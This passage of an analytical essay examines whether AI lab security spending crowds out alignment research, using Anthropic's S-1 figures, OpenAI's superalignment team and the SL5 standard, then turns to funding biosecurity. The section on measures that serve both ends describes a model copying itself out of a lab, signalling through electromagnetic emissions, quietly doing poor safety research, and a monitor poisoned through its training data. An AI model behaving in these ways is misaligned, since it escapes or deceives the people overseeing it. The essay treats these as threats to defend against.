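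Schnure's figures are strong evidence against a general shortage of cash, but they don't explain why the non-oil units cut back more than their industries did. Schnure argues that managers saw fewer good projects. That is less convincing when the rest of each industry cut back less, unless the units differed from their competitors in some way. Headquarters may instead have reacted to a bad year in oil by telling every unit to save. If so, a lab with plenty of cash could also cut its alignment research because of an expensive year elsewhere in the company. Lamont's study therefore shows that separate divisions can draw on the same budget, though not that they always do. A collapse in a company's main source of income is also a far bigger shock than a larger security bill.

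A company that cuts its security budget has extra money and no new project to spend it on. The closest historical parallel is the brief jump in oil prices at the start of the Persian Gulf crisis in 1990, which gave oil producers a windfall without changing their investment opportunities. Harford and Haushalter (1998), in *The Allocation of Free Cash Flow*, found that most of the producers spent it on expansion, although they varied a good deal. Companies whose managers owned more of the shares spent less on expansion. At an AI lab, expansion would mostly mean more computing power, so little of the money cut from security would go to other safety work.

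In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II*, David Scharfstein examined 165 conglomerates in 1979 and found that they tended to even out investment between their divisions. They invested less than similar independent companies did in promising industries and more in unpromising ones. The pattern was strongest in small divisions. If a lab does the same, its alignment team, which is small and earns nothing, might get more than the 3 cents per dollar in the earlier example. But these results are for factories and equipment decades ago, so they are only a rough guide to how a lab treats its researchers.

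### Anthropic's finances

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with American regulators on October 26, ahead of its stock-market listing. The filing gives outsiders a rare look at a lab's finances, and an amendment a week later added third-quarter results. The figures below come from two reports on the amended filing, Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

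| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses, same quarter | $17.5 billion |
| Computing bought under short-term deals, same quarter | $5.0 billion |
| Cash, short-term investments and available credit, end of September | $146.6 billion |
| Purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure | $895.4 billion |

A company with these finances can afford both security and alignment research. The hypothetical lab in the commercial-optimum calculation spent $347 million on security, about 2% of Anthropic's operating expenses for that quarter. The extra $967 million that would have been best for society is less than 1% of Anthropic's available cash and credit. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.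 If security spending reduced Anthropic's alignment research at present, the reason would have to be a decision by its executives, not a shortage of money.

Judging by the company's spending, Anthropic's executives want computing power most. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving its customers. In the third quarter it paid for $5 billion of computing under short-term deals, even though these cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. Any money that a company in this position saves on security could easily go to computing.

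If Anthropic's revenue fell sharply, security and alignment research could end up competing for the money that was left, much as the oil companies' other businesses may have done in 1986. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examines seven computing contracts that add up to $630 billion, and Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that. Many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, so it could lose revenue and still owe money for the chips. It would then have to cut other spending, such as salaries and security contracts. But if Anthropic had already paid for chips that its customers no longer needed, it could let alignment researchers use them at little extra cost.

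As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its directors can therefore approve spending that doesn't maximise profit, but the law doesn't set how much they should spend on safety or how to divide it between security and other work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" in its S-1 filing. Anthropic wrote the filing for investors, who may not welcome such costs, so it is poor evidence of how much the company's leaders would sacrifice for safety.

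Anthropic matches its employees' donations to charity, and its third-quarter accounts include $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for this programme. Some of this may pay for societal defence, depending on which charities employees choose. But the amount Anthropic matches depends on what employees give, so cancelling a security contract would not increase it.

The reported figures do not show separately what Anthropic spends on weight security or on other safety work, and no other leading lab appears to publish these amounts. They would also be hard for a company to calculate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". Part of the safety budget therefore goes to computing, and a company would have to decide which hours of computing count as safety work.

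Anthropic may soon provide a useful test of the three budgeting methods. Rijo reports that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, which would trigger extra safety rules. Its ambitious security projects are due at a similar stage, so its security spending may rise quickly. If alignment spending fell at the same time and nothing else had changed, a shared allowance would be the most likely explanation. Without separate figures for security and alignment, however, outsiders could not tell whether this had happened.

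### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI tried to give alignment research a separate budget. It set up a "superalignment" team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

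The words "up to that date" made the promise smaller than it sounded. If a company has 100 units of computing power when it promises 20% of them, and 1,000 units three years later, the promise still covers 20 units, or 2% of the new total. A fixed amount protects a team from cuts but doesn't grow with the company.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI did not deliver even the fixed amount. They said the leadership repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, although the team never came close to using 20%. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote of a long disagreement with the leadership over the company's "core priorities" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its broader research arm, according to Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s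 Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*.

The people who described the refusals were anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but their accounts agreed. If they are right, OpenAI announced that it would set aside chips for the alignment team, then made the team compete with the rest of the company on every request. Critics accused the company of putting product launches first. Nobody in these accounts blamed security spending. If executives refused the team chips they had promised publicly, they probably would not have given it unpromised money from a cancelled security project. This was one company at a time when chips were scarce, so other labs may treat their alignment teams better.

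The amount of computing power the team actually received is less certain. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary on the software developer site daily.dev, reports that a New Yorker investigation put it at 1–2% of the company's total. This second-hand figure covers only one team and leaves out salaries and any safety work elsewhere in OpenAI, so it isn't the share of OpenAI's budget that went to safety. Other estimates of what labs spend on safety are even less reliable, since many come from machine-written wikis and no lab has published accounts that could confirm them.

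If the figure of 1–2% is about right, it is still a rough guide to how low the pass-through rate could be. If a lab divided any savings in the same proportions as OpenAI reportedly divided its computing power, only one or two cents of each dollar cut from security would reach the alignment team. For the cut to be worthwhile, the team's work would have to be 50 to 100 times as effective per dollar as the security it replaced.

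## What besides money do security and safety work compete for?

A lab can pay for security and alignment research from separate budgets, and the security measures can still slow the research down. A researcher may lose an afternoon waiting for a signature before running an experiment. The strictest protection would probably take up the most time, and the published standard for SL5 describes in fair detail what working under it would be like.

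### A working day at SL5

The standard by Thiergart and colleagues assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with state backing and up to $1 billion. To keep such an attacker out, a lab would develop its most valuable models on a network with no outside connection, so it couldn't sell access to a model over the internet while the model stayed there. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab that is close to fully automating its AI research and would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

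Within this network, "Weight Enclaves" hold the protected weights and every system that reads them directly. These include the systems for training and running models, and those for interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings. Nobody may write code interactively in an enclave, so researchers write their programs elsewhere, and the lab tests and cryptographically signs each one before it goes in. Hardware limits how fast data can leave.

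Every terminal on the network is in a sealed, shielded room, normally without windows. The rules forbid wireless devices, cameras and video calls in the room, and require two authorised people to be present at all times. Anyone without the highest of five vetting grades needs a continuous escort who has it. Read literally, this rule would require an ordinary alignment researcher to have an escort for the whole working day, unless the lab gave researchers the grade meant for custodians of the weights.

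Staff in the higher grades also have to report foreign contacts and give notice of travel, and those in the top grade accept restrictions after they leave the company. The lab repeats its background checks every 13 to 18 months.

A lab can't buy all this quickly. Chip companies need years to design the required security features into their products, and the shielding has to be planned before construction starts. The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the standard, wants labs to start on the slow items now, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its stated goal is "both strong security and operational effectiveness". The standard doesn't estimate what SL5 would cost or how much it would slow research.

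### Researchers' time

Labs will probably build models that need SL5 protection before they can provide it. A member of Apollo Research who wrote about this AI security gap expects that closing it would greatly slow all research, and perhaps safety research most.

Safety researchers mostly experiment on the newest model, for instance to find holes in the systems that monitor it. Anthropic (2026) holds that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems. This research goes best when many people and many AI systems can run many kinds of experiments, but widening access also makes the model easier to steal.

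The essay also lists smaller frictions. Researchers would wait for approval to run an experiment or use a new tool. A false alarm might lock their workspace until somebody cleared it. They could discuss ideas with fewer colleagues and would see fewer results from other teams. The essay still doesn't oppose strict security, which it calls a minimal burden for a company whose technology might cause extreme harm. The list is believable, but it is one researcher's forecast and isn't based on measurements.

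If new security rules slowed each of a hypothetical lab's 100 alignment researchers by 15%, the lab would lose 15 researcher-years of alignment work every year. No security budget would show this loss. To make up for it, the lab would have to hire 18 more researchers, since the rules would slow the new staff too. The table assumes that each researcher costs $1 million a year.

| Slowdown | Researcher-years lost each year | New researchers needed to make up the loss | Annual cost of hiring them |
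|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 6 | $6 million |
| 15% | 15 | 18 | $18 million |
| 30% | 30 | 43 | $43 million |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | $100 million |

A large lab could easily afford the first two rows, but it might not be able to find 18 suitable people. The existing team would also have to spend time training anyone it hired.

Lost time also changes the case for cutting security. Suppose the rules behind the 15% slowdown cost $50 million a year to run. If the lab dropped them and budgets were separate, none of that money would reach the alignment team, but the team would get back 15 researcher-years, worth $15 million at the assumed price. That is equivalent to a pass-through rate of 30%. If the lab instead cut $50 million from data centre guards, the researchers would probably get nothing. An advocate who wants to help alignment research should therefore look for security measures that waste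 researchers' time, which may not be the most expensive ones.

AI agents now do part of the research, and the rules could slow them much more or much less than they slow people. Suppose agents contribute as much alignment work as the 100 researchers do. If the rules slow the people by 15% and the agents by only 5%, the lab loses the equivalent of 20 researcher-years. If they slow the agents by 40% instead, the lab loses 55.

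Either figure is possible. An agent can work inside the isolated network all day and needs no escort, but waiting for approval takes up a larger share of a fast worker's time. If each approval takes an hour, a researcher who needs one after every eight-hour experiment spends 11% of the time waiting, while an agent that needs one after every hour of work spends half its time waiting. The lab can give the agent other work in the meantime, unless the next step depends on the answer. Thiergart and colleagues try to avoid this problem by letting AI systems run experiments on confined machines outside the enclaves, without full human review of the code.

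Researchers could also lose the help of the best models. The essay predicts that a strict lab will limit how its staff use the newest models, because it can't yet trust those models. If the newest model would double a researcher's output and an older one would raise it by 50%, a researcher who has to use the older one gets 25% less done, not counting time spent waiting for approvals.

### Access to models and computing power

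The limit on outgoing data affects some kinds of research much more than others. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the enclave lets out one megabyte a second, copying the weights out would take 23 days, and the lab could set a lower limit if that seemed too short. The same connection could carry about 170,000 words of plain text a second, which is plenty for a team that sends the model questions and reads its answers.

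Interpretability researchers have a harder time, because they need the weights themselves and can produce far more data than the connection can carry. Under the standard, they work inside the enclave, which solves the data problem but subjects them to the rules on signed code. Those rules would make work very slow for someone who likes to change a program every few minutes based on the last run's results.

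Security could also make monitoring harder. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety teams check it for signs of bad intentions. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a lab could save capacity by removing this reasoning before the answers leave the enclave. The monitoring software would then have to run inside the enclave, where every update needs testing and a signature.

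The rules also make computing power less flexible. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and any transfer above the limit has to be made on encrypted disks, so a lab might no longer be able to train one model across several sites. Idle chips in an enclave also can't run a researcher's unsigned experiment. A lab can solve some of this by buying more chips, though OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly had trouble getting chips even without such rules.

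Money does less to resolve competition over access to the weights. Each additional person or program that can reach them adds some risk of theft, however much the lab spends. The lab can, however, pay engineers to build tools that let researchers use a model without reaching its weights, and the case for strict security depends largely on how good those tools can become.

### Whether security is worth the delay

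Brundage agrees that security burdens a company mainly through delay, and less through the cost of staff and equipment. A company could not accept a measure that halved its speed or annoyed its researchers so much that they all left for a competitor. Most measures do far less damage, but adopting all of them at once would be very disruptive, and this disruption is what worries the "security doomers".

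Brundage argues that a lab should concentrate on protecting the weights of its most important models and guard most of its research ideas less strictly, since an employee can remember an idea and pass it on in a sentence. Most employees could use models through the same kind of service that customers use, with stricter rules for the most sensitive models.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly support this. They find that the two lowest security levels impose a minimal burden, while the top two are likely to reshape how a company works. At those top levels, they expect protecting ideas to hurt productivity more than protecting weights, because ideas are spread across conversations and documents throughout the company. They say a lab could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas only at level 2.

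In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) warned of "prohibitive productivity costs" if labs kept employees from learning what other teams know as strictly as secret government programmes do. A lab that protects only its weights could avoid much of this lost productivity, but anyone who stole its ideas could still use them to build a similar model.

Brundage also thinks companies and governments could make security cheaper by sharing the work. Governments and philanthropists could pay for openly published software that lets employees use and retrain a model but not copy it, and many labs could adopt it. Some security tools even save time, such as single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for everything. Nobody has tried very hard to find out how cheap strong weight security could get.

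This reply is convincing for safety research that needs only a model's answers. It is less convincing for interpretability research, which needs the weights, and it doesn't address the approvals and escorts that the SL5 standard would add even for people outside the enclaves. A lab that follows Brundage's advice should expect a smaller slowdown than the Apollo Research essay predicts, with some safety teams slowed more than others.

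### When slower capability research makes up for the loss

The same rules slow the people who make models more capable. That could make up for the lost safety research by delaying dangerous models, which would give alignment researchers more time to finish the work they have to do before those models arrive.

Suppose N researchers would have T years at full speed before someone builds a dangerous model. If security slows safety research by a share s and capability research by a share c, the safety work they complete in time is

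Safety work = N × (1 − s) × T/(1 − c)

Without the security rules it would be N × T. The two are equal when s and c are equal, so slower capability research fully makes up for the loss if c is at least as large as s. With 100 researchers and three years, the results are:

| Safety research slowed by | Capability research slowed by | Years until the dangerous model | Researcher-years of safety work |
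|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.0 | 300 |
| 15% | 5% | 3.2 | 268 |
| 15% | 15% | 3.5 | 300 |
| 15% | 25% | 4.0 | 340 |
| 15% | Any amount, but a rival needs only three years | 3.0 | 255 |

It isn't clear whether strict security would slow safety research or capability research more. Safety research needs broad access to the newest model, but capability research needs large training runs, which would have to happen in an enclave and might no longer be able to span several sites.

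The last row is probably the most realistic for a lab acting alone. Brundage wrote in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead in the main area of competition. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some companies close behind the leaders would see another lab's slowdown as an opportunity. Capability research would slow enough to help only if the same rules applied to all the leading labs, for instance by law.

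Theft can reverse the result. Suppose a rival could steal the lab's model and use it to build a dangerous one in two years instead of three. Without strict security, 100 researchers working at full speed would complete 200 researcher-years of safety work in those two years. If strict security prevents the theft but slows them by 15%, they would complete 255 in three years.

### Security engineers and managers' attention

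Security and alignment teams rarely compete for the same recruits, because few network engineers could switch to interpretability research. They are more likely to compete for engineers who can build secure computer systems, because safety teams also need these engineers, for example to test a dangerous model in isolation.

SL5 would need a lot of these engineers. A leading lab can have billions of lines of code to secure, according to a proposal from IFP, an American think tank. The Apollo Research essay says labs also rely on a lot of software written by small outside developers, and might have to rewrite it themselves. New internal software tends to contain more undiscovered flaws than popular public software, and each engineer the lab hires to write it is another person who could betray the lab.

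Preparing for SL5 already takes specialists' time. According to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, the SL5 project has involved more than 100 security engineers from labs, American intelligence and elsewhere, and its team is now building mock SL5 data centres with labs. A lab can hire more engineers by paying more, but in the short run most of them come from other employers, which may be protecting hospitals or power grids. *The AI infrastructure security shortlist*, however, describes work on critical infrastructure as relatively well supplied with money and talent.

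Security and safety work also compete for managers' attention, which is harder to buy. Karnofsky describes what it took to make Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's refusals. Engineers had to build filters into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff handled complaints from customers the filters had wrongly blocked, or decided who deserved an exemption. The officer in charge of the safety policy met regularly with many departments. Anthropic's leaders can't give a demanding security project that much attention without neglecting other work.

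A company that focuses on some security measures may neglect others. Anthropic's push to protect its weights focused on a few measures, above all limits on outgoing data. Karnofsky thinks this was probably a good bet, but worries that it led the company to neglect many "unsexy" improvements that would have helped against a wider range of threats. Complying with rigid rules can also take up the time of the company's most safety-minded people, who often do much of that work.

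Attention isn't completely fixed, though. Karnofsky credits the policy with making the company build up its security faster and take jailbreaks more seriously than it otherwise would have. This worked when the goal was ambitious but achievable, but the urgency disappeared when staff turned to stopping state attackers, which seemed out of reach.

Starting security projects early saves some attention later. Yonatan Cale's *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* assumes that a lab's chief information security officer has little attention to spare but plenty of money, and recommends projects that other people can run. A lab could lay extra network cables years before it needs them. It could also find out which websites its employees depend on and arrange replacements, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia, before it disconnects from the internet.

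### Staff goodwill

Brundage observes that even ordinary measures such as company phones and two-factor login annoy employees, so windowless rooms without phones would annoy them much more. If strict rules drove away five of the lab's 100 alignment researchers each year, and each took a year to replace, the lab would lose as much work as if the whole team worked 5% slower.

Some employees couldn't comply even if they wanted to. Thiergart notes that many technical staff at American labs are not US citizens, and that government clearances take too long for the industry. Few engineers want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. Higher pay would keep some employees, but probably not those who value open discussion or could earn as much at a rival.

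Resentment of security can also make other safety work harder. Karnofsky warns that very burdensome rules with modest benefits may turn a wide range of people against safety in general, and that staff who find a rule unreasonable will often comply with its wording but ignore its purpose. If an alignment team then asks these colleagues to help with a new test, they may be less willing.

A lab can use up less of its researchers' goodwill by testing new security tools before it needs them. Cale suggests giving researchers an early version of a secure tool for accessing the weights, letting them complain about it, and allowing them to work as before while engineers improve it. If the lab waits for an emergency, it would have to force everyone to use whatever its engineers could build in time.

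AI may make some security restrictions less burdensome. Good security practice gives each employee access only to what the job requires, but *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* notes that very detailed permissions annoy staff and take people a long time to set up. If AI systems could set up and adjust these permissions, a researcher might get the right access in seconds instead of waiting for an administrator.

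### Measures that serve both ends

Many security measures that keep thieves out also limit the harm that a careless employee or a misbehaving AI system can do. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a model used inside a lab could become an insider threat, for example by trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. A connection that takes 23 days to carry the weights would slow the model as much as a spy. Logs of who used the weights help an investigator in either case, and requiring two people to approve a transfer can prevent mistakes as well as theft.

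Thiergart and colleagues write that defences against misaligned AI "substantially overlap" with defences against states. For example, shielding that stops spies from picking up the computers' electromagnetic signals could also stop an advanced model from sending messages by varying those signals.

Security also protects alignment research. The Apollo Research essay points out that an attacker who can't steal a model may still be able to sabotage it. For example, a lab might use a simpler AI system to monitor a more powerful one, and an attacker could corrupt the monitor by planting examples in its training data. The SL5 standard would require labs to quarantine all outside data until they have screened it, but it acknowledges that the best screening available can't stop sophisticated attackers.

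Any calculation about cutting security should include these additional benefits. In the earlier example, a cut in security broke even at a pass-through rate of 0.2. If each dollar of security also prevents $1 of harm from careless staff and misbehaving AI, then at that pass-through rate each dollar cut causes $1 of net harm.

Not all security spending has this double use. A background check on an employee reveals nothing about a model, and the first version of the SL5 standard includes no measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI. Thiergart doubts any system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely and thinks containment can only delay an escape. A model can also do harm without sending anything out, for instance by quietly doing poor safety research. To catch that, a lab needs the monitoring and interpretability work that its safety researchers do.

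## Who should pay for defences that protect everyone, such as biosecurity?

A security measure inside a lab protects something the lab owns, whereas a network that tests sewage for new viruses protects millions of people who have no dealings with the lab. The lab would gain little by paying for such a network, so it probably would not buy one even if it had money to spare. Somebody else has to pay for it or make the lab pay.

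### Why markets provide too little

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can be shut out. An outbreak warning is one example, since a resident who hears it takes nothing from the neighbours and a city can hardly keep it from people who refused to contribute. Each resident does best by letting the others pay, and if enough of them do this, nobody builds the warning system. Asking people what the warning is worth to them doesn't solve the problem, because anyone who expects to be billed that amount has a reason to understate it.

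Alignment research has the same difficulty. In *The limits of liability* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that many labs can use the same finding at once, and that it is hard to use an idea while keeping it secret.

In *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should buy. Someone who buys a sandwich compares its price with the benefit to one person. Everybody shares the same unit of a public good, so the benefits have to be added up before comparing them with the cost:

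MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is what one more unit is worth to the first person, and so on for all n people, while MC is what that unit costs. Society should keep buying until the sum of the MBs falls to MC.

Suppose a country has 100 million households and five labs, and a sewage-testing station costs $10 million a year. The first station is worth 50 cents a year to each household and $1 million a year to each lab, which would face public anger if its model helped cause an outbreak. The second station is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on.

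| Station | Worth to one lab | Worth to all five labs | Worth to all households | Total worth | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $1.0 million | $5.0 million | $50.0 million | $55.0 million | $10 million |
| 2nd | $0.5 million | $2.5 million | $25.0 million | $27.5 million | $10 million |
| 5th | $0.2 million | $1.0 million | $10.0 million | $11.0 million | $10 million |
| 6th | $0.2 million | $0.8 million | $8.3 million | $9.2 million | $10 million |

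The country should use taxes to build five stations, because they would cost each household 50 cents a year and be worth about $1.14 a year to it. No lab would pay for even one station, and neither would all five labs together.

### Which defences a company can sell

Companies will supply a defence without a public scheme if they can charge for it. A bank that pays to find flaws in its software gets most of the benefit itself, so cyber-defence sells well. According to EconoTimes' *AI Firms Build Cybersecurity Businesses as Model Risks Grow* (2026), Anthropic's stock-market filing describes cybersecurity as a near-term opportunity. Anthropic's product Claude Security examines customers' code and helps write fixes. OpenAI lets approved security firms build commercial products on its cyber models, and its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, expects a "huge business" within two years.

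The customers have good reasons to buy. Erik Bernhardsson, co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Modal, said that an attacker can now exploit a vulnerable system in a few hours (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026, *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*). Modal uses the models in place of some expensive outside consultants. Another founder said that many of the flaws these tools repair are in older systems, so demand could fall once companies have fixed those.

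Even in cybersecurity, the market neglects software that everybody uses and nobody owns. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic offers participating open-source projects a free scanner, but nobody checks its findings before they reach the maintainers, and Anthropic warns that some may be wrong. Anthropic donates computing time, which it has plenty of, but the maintainers have to supply the skilled labour. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) also asks governments to fund engineers for water utilities, regional hospitals and rural electric cooperatives, which need protection they can't afford.

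Some biodefence products can also attract commercial money. In October 2025 the New York company Valthos announced $30 million in funding from investors including the OpenAI Startup Fund, Lux Capital and Founders Fund (PYMNTS, *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats*). Valthos builds AI systems that identify what a biological sequence does and update medicines to match. GMX reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called this OpenAI's first biosecurity investment and part of an effort to build "countervailing technologies". A month later OpenAI led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio, a start-up that works against AI-enabled bioweapons. According to Channel Africa, Kwon said OpenAI wanted to make the whole ecosystem more resilient.

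The two rounds total $45 million, of which OpenAI supplied only part. OpenAI received shares in return, so both companies will eventually need paying customers, which could be drug companies or governments. If a government buys the product, taxpayers fund the defence, and the investors have paid only to develop it.

| Defence | Who might buy it | What other people get without paying |
|---|---|---|
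| Finding flaws in a company's own software | The company | Somewhat safer suppliers and customers |
| Repairing open-source software | Few users, since each can wait for another to pay | The same repair |
| Vaccines and antivirals | Patients, insurers and governments, mostly once an outbreak has begun | Less infection |
| A stockpile of respirators | Governments, and some hospitals | Power, water and medical care during a pandemic |
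| Cleaner indoor air | Building owners, if tenants will pay more rent | Less infection among visitors and their families |
| Disease surveillance | Governments | The warning |

Shops can easily sell single respirators, but it is much harder to sell a stockpile that may go unused for 30 years, or a vaccine factory kept ready for a virus nobody has made yet. Anthropic's list of measures for governments to support includes stockpiles, surveillance and cleaner air, which are the things its own customers are least likely to buy.

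### Charging whoever creates the risk

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou argued that the state could tax an activity by the amount of harm it does to others. A polluter who has to pay this tax pollutes only when the benefit is larger than the harm. If a new model added $20 million a year to the expected damage from biological attacks, its developer would owe that amount each year. Courts already apply a similar rule to dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand. The neighbour has to compensate you, no matter how carefully they kept the tiger.

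There is some evidence that labs create such a risk. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly better plans for acquiring biological weapons with help from a leading AI model. Better plans don't necessarily lead to weapons, so the trials don't show how much expected harm a model adds, and setting a tax would require that estimate.

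The labs can answer that pandemics are much older than AI. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) attributes many biological dangers to causes independent of AI, such as globalisation and ecological change. Anthropic notes that biological defences also protect against natural outbreaks and conventional bioterrorism. Both companies have a financial interest in making this argument, but it is true and a good reason not to make labs pay the full cost.

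Even with perfect data, people could disagree about how much AI labs should pay. Suppose outbreaks would cost $60 billion in an average year without AI, and AI adds another $20 billion. A programme costing $8 billion a year would reduce both by a quarter. If the labs pay according to their share of the harm, they owe $2 billion a year. But perhaps the government should have spent $7 billion a year even if nobody had invented AI. The labs could then argue that they added only $1 billion to the annual cost.

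A tax on revenue doesn't work for a model that has been stolen or given away, because no company collects revenue from the copies. The state could charge the developer before the model spreads, but a small developer might have little money. It could also make a lab pay for damage done with a stolen copy. That seems harsh on the victim of a crime, though the lab was better placed than anyone else to prevent the theft.

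Foreign developers are also difficult to charge. Weil warns that strict national rules may drive AI development abroad, and that a court judgment is hard to enforce against a company with no assets in the country. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. A tax on sales would work better than a tax on laboratories, because foreign companies that sell to domestic customers would owe it too. In an article for Brookings, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood favour taxing the consumption of AI services for a different reason: such a tax doesn't discourage investment in the equipment. But a sales tax would still miss free downloads from foreign websites.

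Pigou's tax may not be the best way to control the risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is inadequate when developers disagree about the danger and the regulator can't observe each developer's beliefs. They recommend that the regulator decide whether a model needs a restricted trial first, then use the results to approve or withdraw it.

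The tax also doesn't have to pay for any defences. It changes a lab's behaviour because the lab has to pay it, even if the government spends the proceeds on roads. Someone who wants labs to fund biosecurity needs a separate argument for spending the money there.

### Charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed instead that the party that can avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. For a biological attack, that may be the companies that sell synthetic DNA. An attacker who needs to order DNA has to get past them whether the advice came from an AI lab's own service, a stolen model or a foreign model. The rule therefore avoids most of the problems with missing owners and foreign developers.

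Screening by these companies is largely voluntary in the United States. SlashGear's *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* describes the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, a bill that would require the companies to check orders and customers and to keep records. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed an open letter in June 2026 supporting mandatory screening. The requirement would cost OpenAI nothing because another industry would do the work, but this isn't a reason to oppose it.

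Screening is getting harder, however. The Commission cites late-2025 research in which AI tools redesigned dangerous proteins so that they kept their function but most commercial screening programs missed them. A small DNA company may not be able to keep up with the best AI labs. The government could still require the company to screen and give it the money for better software, because the party best placed to act doesn't also have to bear the cost.

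By the same reasoning, a lab should protect its own weights, since nobody else can do it as cheaply. Anthropic's framework divides the work roughly this way, treating weight security as the developer's duty, and surveillance and stockpiles as investments for governments, industry and civil society together. Anthropic doesn't propose a levy to pay for these investments. Calabresi's rule is also of little help here, because nobody can cheaply prevent a virus from jumping from a bat to a person, and society still needs vaccines when one does.

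### Charging the people protected, or the people with money

Samuelson's condition suggests that everyone should pay taxes to fund defences against natural outbreaks, because everyone benefits. In the example with the sewage stations, each household would pay 50 cents and gain more than that in return. The tax doesn't depend on whether the next dangerous virus comes from an animal, a laboratory accident or a stolen model.

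Critics of general taxation say that it makes the victims pay for protection from a danger that somebody else profits from. It also leaves labs' incentives unchanged, because if taxpayers covered the whole cost of defending against misused models, a lab would save nothing by making its next model less useful to terrorists. General taxation is a better way to pay for defences against the risk that would exist without AI than against the risk that labs add.

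National taxes can't solve the whole problem, because each country can wait for others to pay, just as households can. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, has set up a fund for the first response to an outbreak. But Gavi says the world still lacks a predictable source of money for deploying vaccines and medicines on the scale an engineered pandemic would require, and it suggests that development banks could help.

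A fourth principle is to charge whoever can best afford it. Whether that includes the labs depends on how one measures wealth. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits and received a combined $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. But a lab without profits can still have plenty of cash. A tax on income would mostly fall on the companies that supply and distribute AI, while a tax on share values would also fall on the labs.

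Charging according to ability to pay doesn't require proving who caused a risk, so it can be done even when no responsible party can be found. But it gives no reason to charge a rich AI company more than an equally rich oil company, or to spend the money on biosecurity rather than schools.

### Proposals to tax AI companies

American politicians proposed several taxes on AI in 2026. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) lists three purposes such a tax could serve: sharing the gains from AI more fairly, addressing specific harms, and giving the public a stake in the companies. A biosecurity levy would address a specific harm, but the leading proposals mostly serve the other two purposes. The details in the table come from Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) and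 Thomson Reuters.

| Who proposed it | What companies would pay | Where the money would go |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives Jacobs, Casar and Foushee | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is more, with higher rates if unemployment exceeds 5% | Jobs in building, infrastructure and care |
| Senator Mark Kelly | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and "excess profits" | Job programmes and unemployment benefits |
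| Senator Bernie Sanders | A one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million | Dividends for the public, education, health care and housing |
| Senator Ron Wyden | A tax on the gross receipts of data-centre operators | Chiefly people whom AI harms economically |
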